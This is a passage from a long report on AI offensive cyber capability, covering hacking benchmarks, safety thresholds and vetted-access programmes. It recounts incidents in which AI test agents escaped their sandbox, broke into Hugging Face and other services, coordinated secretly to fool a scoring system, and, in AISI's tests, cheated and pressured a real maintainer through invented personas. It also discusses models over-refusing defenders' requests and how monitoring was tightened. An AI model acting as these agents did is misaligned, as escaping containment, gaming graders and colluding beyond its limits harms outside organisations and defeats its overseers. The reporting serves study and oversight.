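Most public models got stuck at the sandbox or earlier. Lee and Brumley argue that more turns would not have helped much, because failed attempts often ended with turns left and Mythos Preview succeeded within the same limit. They also ran a second version with reminders to continue, since some models might have given up too easily. The reminders raised GPT-5.5's count inside the sandbox from 13 to 22 and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 16 to 8. GPT-5.5 did not get past the sandbox more often with the reminders, which supports Lee and Brumley's argument.

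The surrounding software mattered less than it did in the ARTEMIS study. In Codex, GPT-5.5 exploited one flaw to run its own code, at about $10 an attempt instead of $51. Mythos Preview did so with 18 flaws in the basic set-up, but at about $204 an attempt.

Counting the best of three attempts makes sense for an attacker who can try again unnoticed, but it is a poor measure of reliability. On the 18 flaws that Mythos Preview fully exploited, it typically succeeded in two attempts out of three. ExploitBench also doesn't test whether a model can add a useful payload, get it past security software (which BypassGym tests) or handle an unknown version of the browser.

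Two months after Lee and Brumley's paper, CAISI reported that the best models exploited 20 of the 41 flaws, on average, to run their own code. CAISI also reported overall scores, which include credit for the lower levels, so a model can score fairly well without completing an exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% this way.

In September GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning the model may have seen the flaws or published exploits for them during training, so the company built a new set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. The model scored 39% on this set, according to *GPT-6 Astra* on the company blog noze. The score could be lower because the model had remembered some of the old answers, because the new flaws are harder, or both. But memory cannot explain everything the model did, because during the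 test it found two zero-days in V8 and used them in an exploit.

### Time horizons

AISI also summarises models' results on its narrow tasks as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert needs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability. This means AISI expects the model to succeed four times out of five at similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The model itself may take more or less time, and it will sometimes succeed at longer tasks.

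To calculate a horizon, AISI first needs to know how long each task takes a person. It timed people on more than a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. It then looks at how a model's success rate changes with task length and finds the length at which the rate is 80%.

In February 2026 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Over a year, doubling every eight months multiplies the horizon by 2.8, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by almost six. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out.

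Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten security professionals and found that AI offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI derives a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software tasks from the work of the non-profit METR. These estimates are closer than one might expect, given that they use different tasks and reliability levels.

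Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend. At one doubling every 4.7 months, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months. Mythos Preview came out seven months after Sonnet 4.5, and on every attempt it solved all six tasks in AISI's suite that take an expert at least eight hours. The comparison probably exaggerates the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time and six tasks are very few. AISI does not know whether the jump marks a new trend.

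AISI may not be able to find out with these tasks, because the longest takes an expert 12 hours and AISI needs some failures to see where a model becomes unreliable. It allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, compared with 100 million on The Last Ones. Without this cap, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The cap keeps results comparable over time, but it also means the horizons understate what an attacker with a normal budget could get from the same model.

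### A scale based on odds

CAISI combines results from different tests into one score. A 400-point gain multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task has odds of 1 to 1. Gaining 400 points raises its odds to 10 to 1, which is a 10 in 11 chance, or about 91%.

If the initial chance is *p* and the gain is *g* points, the new odds are *p* / (1 − *p*) × 10^(*g*/400). A gain of 400 points would raise a 10% chance to about 53% and a 90% chance to about 99%. A gain of 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which raises a 50% chance to 64%.

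A modest improvement in a model's reliability at each step can sharply increase how often it completes a long attack. The Last Ones, for example, has 32 steps. With one try at each, a model that succeeds at 90% of steps would finish the attack about 3% of the time, while one that succeeds at 98.9% would finish about 70% of the time. Real agents can retry, and a mistake at one step may affect the next, so actual results will differ, but the increase can still be sudden.

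CAISI adapted the method from item response theory, which examiners use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates at the same time. The method can compare models that attempted different sets of tasks, although a model that attempted few tasks gets a less certain score. The points describe the odds of solving test tasks, so a score 400 points higher does not mean ten times the damage. If a model solves every task, the results put no upper limit on its ability.

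### Harder tests in autumn 2026

Tests have quickly become less useful as models improve. On Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, the best score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* by Irregular, a company that tests AI models. Irregular keeps many of its own challenges private so that they don't end up in training data.

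AISI wrote in April that networks without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. Its next network, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research and took five months to design, build and secure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as saying the network "was solved the first time we used it".

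The Zero Energy network has three separately administered Windows environments, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, endpoint protection and a special workstation for administrators. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review the design. The Last Ones contains an attack route planned by its designers, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that nobody deliberately put one into Zero Energy. The models received only the goal of gaining administrator control of the research section.

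Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, although it had the best result on The Last Ones a few months earlier. A high score on The Last Ones is evidently a poor predictor of whether a model can break into a better-protected network.

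According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Straits Times' figure of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra presumably refers to its fastest run. The models tested their own theories about the network and wrote or repaired tools as they went. AISI had not seen such original research on its earlier networks.

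But Zero Energy was easier than AISI intended. A badly configured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the externally facing machines. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation. The systems had no patches from September 2026 or later, and no human or AI security staff responded to the attack.

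AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of what the models can do, since they might do better with more money, better software around them or a person to guide them. But the result isn't a floor for attacks on real companies, where a working router and an alert security team could lower the success rate.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real, current software and hardware without planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved any at the highest level, Elite. On longer, multi-stage attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. Evasion barely changed, at 51% for Sol and 52% for Astra, so a model can get better at breaking in without getting much better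 at staying hidden.

### Defenders and budgets

The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for raising alarms. Adding a defender could address this, but it makes results harder to interpret. In the study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, a lone attacker took over the whole of one network, while an attacker facing an AI defender took none of it. The takeover came in the last of four sessions and took 22 hours, whereas the session with the defender lasted less than seven. The lone attacker had taken only three machines in its first session, which lasted about four hours, so lack of time may explain part of the defender's apparent effect.

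Time and tokens affect undefended tests too. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) studied this on seven benchmarks, including The Last Ones and 71 capture-the-flag tasks. Larger budgets improved the cyber results substantially, and newer models generally gained more from them. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore make progress look slower than it is. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

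There is no single correct budget. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that results at high budgets show what a well-funded attacker could achieve, and those at low budgets show what almost anyone could. They recommend publishing results for the whole range of budgets. The distinction is becoming less important as prices fall. At GPT-6.2 Astra's average cost per token on Zero Energy, 100 million tokens would cost about $230.

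The conditions can also make a test too hard. Real attackers have internet access, but AISI ran Zero Energy without it. In August AISI had reported that agents with internet access acted against real people outside a cyber test. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened the controls, and then resumed most of its work around the end of September, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

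### AgentCyberRange

Results from a Chinese university show how much test design can matter. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts but solved less than a third of the tasks on a different set of simulated targets.

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) divides an intrusion into two parts. The first uses 15 real web applications with 110 flaws, including 18 zero-days and 36 that the researchers added. The second uses eight company-like networks that they built, with 156 internal machines, most of them decoys. Software checks each claimed success, for example by looking for a marker that the agent must leave on a machine it controls.

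GPT-5.5 running in Codex did best of the six systems. Starting with only an address, it solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the post-exploitation tasks on average. With detailed hints, such as the type of flaw or its CVE number, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%.

The agents often failed to find the flaws. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws that were two clicks or other actions from the starting page, but only 11% of those that were six away. Inside the networks, agents wasted effort on decoys and overlooked useful information. In one example, they took over a company's internal wiki but did not properly search it for the passwords to the next system, though an experienced intruder would probably have started with that search.

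Results also varied a lot between attempts. GPT-5.5 failed to exploit a server with Metasploit in one attempt but succeeded in another by writing its own exploit. Counting the best of three attempts raises its web score from 16.1% to 28.2% and its post-exploitation score from 31.7% to 43.9%.

Some of the networks had antivirus software or an AI defender. Agents could change a program after the antivirus removed it, but they repeatedly triggered traps and left warnings in the logs. This fits what Google reported about ARTEX and similar frameworks.

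The low scores partly reflect the test rules. Liu and colleagues stopped every task after two hours, and Zero Energy took the newer models much longer. The researchers also tested models with safeguards on and left out 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue. However, the time limit does not explain why agents ignored the wiki.

*RangeFactory* (2026) found a similar weakness on a larger scale. Its software automatically combined known flaws into 1,148 simulated networks. Models had trouble continuing an attack after the first break-in, and did better with more information about the task. Automatic construction could help evaluators replace tests that are no longer useful, although each of these networks has a single planned route from one CVE to the next, unlike Zero Energy.

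### How results trigger safety thresholds

AI companies use such tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes High and Critical levels for cyber capability. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a complete new attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

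Neither condition specifies a test score, so people have to judge whether the evidence shows that it has been met. Easy tests are most useful for ruling out a danger. A model that cannot finish The Last Ones, even with a generous budget, is very unlikely to take over a well-defended company. If a model does finish it, the evaluator needs a harder test to find out whether the model could take over such a company.

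OpenAI began treating models as High in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, based on recent tests and expert assessments. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that the model was Critical, the first to receive that label. ExploitBench alone could not have settled this, because it uses flaws that are already known. OpenAI's experts also had the model attack a hardened browser and operating system. It found new flaws in both, and its browser exploit could run commands on the computer when someone opened a malicious page.

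Because of this decision, OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards, and restricted access to the most advanced cyber functions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the Critical label requires safeguards even when only the company's own staff use the model. These include encrypted copies of the model and monitoring that can alert a person to stop the model's work.

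Irregular was more cautious than OpenAI, concluding that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In Irregular's browser test, the model ran code inside the browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox. The two companies tested different targets and may have defined "hardened" differently, so both could be right. The disagreement matters because OpenAI's threshold depends on that word.

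Zero Energy is the closest public test of the second condition, since the models had only a goal and had to find their own way in. Its results support OpenAI's decision, with reservations about the router and the missing defenders, but AISI published them three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI both wrote the threshold and decided whether its model had crossed it. It chose the stricter label and accepted a delay, but a company under more commercial pressure might read similar evidence differently.

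The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned that Zero Energy does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security the NCSC commonly sees. Tarnfield Freight, whose portal went unpatched for six weeks, would be an easier target than Zero Energy.

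The Critical level also concerns what a model can do on its own. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, and most attackers in the known ARTEX cases gave their agents at least some direction. A model well below the Critical level could still save such attackers weeks of work.

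## The Hugging Face intrusion: an AI system attacking outside its test

Tests such as Zero Energy are supposed to keep a model's attacks inside a simulated network. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Nobody had told these agents to attack Hugging Face, unlike the agents in the PaperCut and ARTEX campaigns, which a person had set to work against outside organisations.

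### The test and the break-in

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks built from real flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel and Chrome's V8, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. In each task, an agent must exploit a flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it did not plan to release. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Like CAISI in its tests, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

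The agents got onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems using software flaws and credentials left exposed online. They ran commands on 41 production servers, collected more credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. They went from their first command on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

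Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets its users download. The company later said the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected to ExploitGym or a similar test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

The agents also used four accounts on four other services. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had accessed the systems of Modal, a cloud-computing company. According to OpenAI's August report, they accessed only one Modal customer's application, and Modal says its own platform was not compromised.

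### How the two companies noticed

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. It uses a language model to pick out real threats from its security alerts, and a combination of signals exposed the attack. Its staff first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines. AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of the usual days.

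Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, but many had stopped running early on the 12th, so the company's response does not fully explain why the attack subsided. Outside investigators could not determine why those agents stopped.

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems led its staff to investigate, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were involved.

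OpenAI's August report shows a much longer delay between the first problematic behaviour and the company's discovery than the minimum of one week The Decoder pointed out at the time. Around 26 May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to a running ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The company concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

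### What the agents were looking for

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and said they had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, studied about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and found a more unusual motive. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

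Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting anything. They could have passed by submitting those flags, but they believed that the scoring software would read their records and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. OpenAI had not set up any such check. Much of the agents' joint work over the next few days went into finding ways to fool it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. This was the main motive for about 60% of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, while about 30% mainly sought solutions or other agents' records.

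These percentages are uncertain, partly because the investigators had too much material to read and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details, though METR says any important removals are marked in the text.

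### Similar behaviour at the AI Security Institute

In July, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked for cheating sometimes attempted prohibited shortcuts in its cyber tasks. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked computers outside the task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* counts five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives a 14.1% rate of such attempts for GPT-5.4. AISI used another model to detect the attempts and warns that this method may have missed some.

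More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than weaker ones, which suggests to AISI that how a company trains a model matters a great deal. When AISI asked the models about their attempts to cheat, the models described them as wrong less than half the time.

A week later, on 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and shut down the tests within an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35.

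In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm, but says that in several cases only a person's vigilance prevented it.

AISI had given these agents internet access to download tools, so unlike OpenAI's agents, they had not escaped. AISI had not told them what not to do online, and it is not certain when they understood that they were dealing with real people.

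### Why the agents broke the rules

AISI attributes its own incident to the agents trying to complete their task and looking for other ways when the obvious routes failed. OpenAI's first statement took a similar view of the Hugging Face attack, and good evidence supports it. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

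But some agents deliberately gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how the scoring worked, which a single-minded pursuit of the task does not explain. OpenAI thinks this cooperation came from training in which it rewarded agents for working together.

Others blame the test, in which OpenAI gave very persistent agents impossible tasks, removed the usual safeguards and restarted the test after several warnings. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, rejects talk of "rogue AI" and calls the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety. Some commentators suspected a publicity stunt, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, but that is hard to believe because the incident led OpenAI to shut down a research model and California to sue the company.

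Poor test design gave the agents the opportunity to attack, but it doesn't explain why they went ahead when they recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. The agents' behaviour is the best evidence that the models disregard limits they understand.

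The agents still observed some limits. One agent asked the others whether it should email a real researcher for access to some data. Another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. The agents also seldom showed interest in deceiving people. At least 96 of the records contained output that agents had falsified, but the falsifications were small experiments aimed at the scoring software.

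Several experiments could show which explanation matters most:

- Researchers could repeat the test using only tasks that someone has solved. If the attacks stopped, impossible tasks would be the main cause. AISI already has some evidence against this, because in some runs an agent broke the rules even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.
- They could state the limits clearly. OpenAI found that agents attempting ExploitGym were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when it used the instructions and software from its public products. This preliminary result suggests that the models can respect limits, but the July agents had recognised some limits without such instructions and ignored them.
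- They could compare models with different training. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally rewarded the research model for cheating and for probing the systems around its tasks, and that the probing became more common during training. If a similar model without those rewards behaved well, the problem would look like a correctable mistake.
- They could look for the same behaviour in ordinary work. There are already examples from training. An agent that was supposed to recreate a software library broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it.

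The most direct experiment would be to run the same research model again under different conditions. Only OpenAI can do that, because it has restricted access to the model and the outside investigators never had access. Their agreement with the company also excluded from their investigation how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

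### Changes to testing

OpenAI stopped running ExploitGym on 20 July and the research model by 25 July. It now requires high-risk agents to work in isolated virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. It has also expanded the software that checks models' actions and written reasoning, and its most serious alerts now reach staff day or night. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false.

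The company says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But AISI found that models often cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning, so monitors also have to recognise such behaviour from the models' actions.

AISI now requires staff to justify giving agents internet access. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that tasks can be solved as intended. These measures should make accidents less likely, but Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

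### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He wants a court to declare these practices a public nuisance, order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from them. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that no court has ruled on the claims.

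The complaint says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 cases. A loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack, and in late July OpenAI said it knew of no other incident as serious as the one at Hugging Face. Still, the frequency of these incidents makes it harder to accept that the July attack resulted from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", as the company described it.

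IBTimes UK also describes an alleged escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, in which an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. If this is accurate, OpenAI detected the problem far sooner than in July but was still slow to stop it.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the state was singling the company out for a problem every major AI lab has found. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would continue to work with the attorney general. AISI's results support him on the first point, since Anthropic's model took 17 of the 19 actions in AISI's incident. But they have little bearing on the state's main accusations, which concern what OpenAI told the public and how it responded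 to its own warnings.

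## Trusted Access for Cyber: vetting the users of capable models

Like Hugging Face's staff in July, many defenders were finding that commercial AI models refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The leading AI companies now try to avoid this by checking who their users are and relaxing safeguards for those who pass. OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and Anthropic and Google run similar programmes.

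### The same question from a tester and a burglar

Suppose Tarnfield Freight hires a tester to find out whether the flaw in its delivery portal could do any damage. The tester asks a model for a working exploit. An intruder who wants the customer records could type the same request. Asking for an explanation helps little, since the intruder can lie and the tester can't prove in a chat that Tarnfield's directors agreed to the test. Refusing the request therefore stops the honest tester along with the intruder, while answering it helps both.

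Companies also use filters, separate programs that screen requests for signs of misuse. But because malicious requests are rare, even an accurate filter may flag mostly harmless ones. For example, a model might receive a million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. A filter that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would stop 990 malicious requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the requests it stopped would be malicious. Ten malicious requests would still get through, and an attacker whose request was stopped could reword it and try again.

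The company could make the filter less sensitive, but the filter would then miss more attacks. For half of the flagged requests to be malicious, the filter would have to flag only about one harmless request in a thousand while still catching 99% of the malicious ones.

Vetting users changes these numbers without improving the filter. Suppose that security professionals sent 9,000 of the 9,990 harmless requests that the filter flagged, and that the company verifies these professionals and stops filtering their requests. The filter would then flag 1,980 requests, half of them malicious. This assumes that no attacker gets verified, because a verified attacker could send malicious requests unfiltered.

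### OpenAI's three levels of access

At first OpenAI checked individuals' identities automatically and made arrangements with a limited number of organisations. In April it expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). Individuals could apply on a web page, and companies through an OpenAI representative. The table shows the three levels of access as of 7 May, based on OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

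| Access | Intended work | What stayed blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, for everyone | General use and ordinary programming | Higher-risk security work, such as writing an exploit for a published flaw |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Reviewing code, analysing malware, checking that patches work | Attacks on live or third-party systems, stealing credentials, staying hidden, deploying malware |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks | Uses beyond those OpenAI had approved |

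The top level was a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for people who protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI had trained the model mainly to refuse fewer requests, and did not expect it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Members got access to this more permissive model in exchange for stricter identity checks and closer monitoring.

From 1 June, individuals who used the most permissive models had to turn on phishing-resistant login. An attacker with a fake login page can collect a password and a texted code and use both immediately, but a hardware key or passkey works only with the genuine site. Organisations could instead attest that their staff login already had this protection.

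OpenAI may also restrict the permissive models where it cannot see how people use them, because it then has less information for recognising an attack. This can affect customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, under which OpenAI does not store their requests, and customers who reach the models through another company's platform. But a testing firm may want its requests not to be stored, because they can describe flaws that its clients haven't fixed. The firms with the most sensitive work may have to choose between confidentiality and the more useful model.

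An identity check, such as a passport scan, can show who is using a model, but it also leaves open which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. OpenAI wrote that wider access would require more confidence about all three.

### Daybreak Blue, Daybreak Red and GPT-6 Cyber

In August OpenAI reorganised the two upper levels under the name Daybreak. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's general model without the filters, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained for security work. Since 1 September, individual members at either level have needed a hardware key.

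OpenAI measured the difference with a set of requests for advanced work, such as developing exploits and escalating privileges. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model at the time, completed 1.5% of them with the usual filters and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue. Removing the filters made almost no difference because the model itself still refused. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber, which researchers had complained was still refusing persistently, completed 57.3%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the new model for Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

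OpenAI designed this test around the riskiest requests, so the 2.0% does not mean that the model refuses nearly all of Blue members' daily work. A model that refuses less is also not always better. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws and writing reports about them, partly because its reports were sometimes too short. It also scored lower on ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 turns.

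OpenAI set tighter limits on its stronger models. When it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level, it allowed defensive tasks such as code review but blocked exploit creation, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. It planned to give Daybreak members more access later. On 5 November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for authorised security research that it also rates Critical. A small group of Daybreak Red customers got access first, and the rest were to follow over several weeks. On the same day OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*, and widened early testing of Astra through Blue, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*.

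The new safeguards go beyond identity checks. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* describes checks on whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do, and limits on requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure. Requests from customers' own software must come from approved networks by default, which makes a stolen access key much less useful to someone outside those networks.

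OpenAI also had to consider what GPT-6 Cyber might do by accident. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the model's training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, because customers feared that a test of their own company could spread to another. In OpenAI's tests without the usual safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. So vetting users had not been enough to make the earlier model safe to use without supervision.

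Defenders have a strong reason to want access. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown, serious flaws in the Firefox browser and to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* puts the cost of the Linux work at $1.2 million, which is less than $1,300 per flaw. Johnson reports that the owners had patched everything. The Indian Express more cautiously reports that Mozilla had begun to release fixes and that OpenAI had sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. The difference matters because an attacker with a similar model could look for any flaws that remain unfixed.

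### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In early April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, whose results on The Last Ones and ExploitBench were then exceptional. It released the model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could first find and fix flaws in their own software. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) put the number of organisations at about 40. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* gives nearly 50 and names Apple, Amazon, Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Microsoft and NVIDIA among them.

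In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, including water and power companies, telecom firms and healthcare providers. It chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

This is staged release, which gives defenders a head start without assuming that a company can keep a capability to itself forever. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months and feared that some would release them without safeguards. The head start was far shorter on some tasks, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks and it matched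 the first version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones.

By June the members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. One member, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model to India*. A head start is only useful if owners can install the fixes in time, and Anthropic conceded that checking, disclosing and patching flaws had become the slow part. Somewhat reassuringly, Mosk found that the extra disclosures brought no measurable rise in exploited flaws.

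In early June, Anthropic said it had not yet developed the safeguards needed for a public release. About a week later, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). Either the safeguards were nearly finished when Anthropic made the first statement, or its standard for release was more flexible than the statement suggested.

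In April, OpenAI argued against restricting capable models to a small group of approved partners and wanted to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers could adapt, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, said attackers did not need the most advanced models to cause real harm. If so, withholding the best model hurts defenders more than attackers. Anthropic answered that a slower release was needed to slow the arms race that hackers' use of AI had started.

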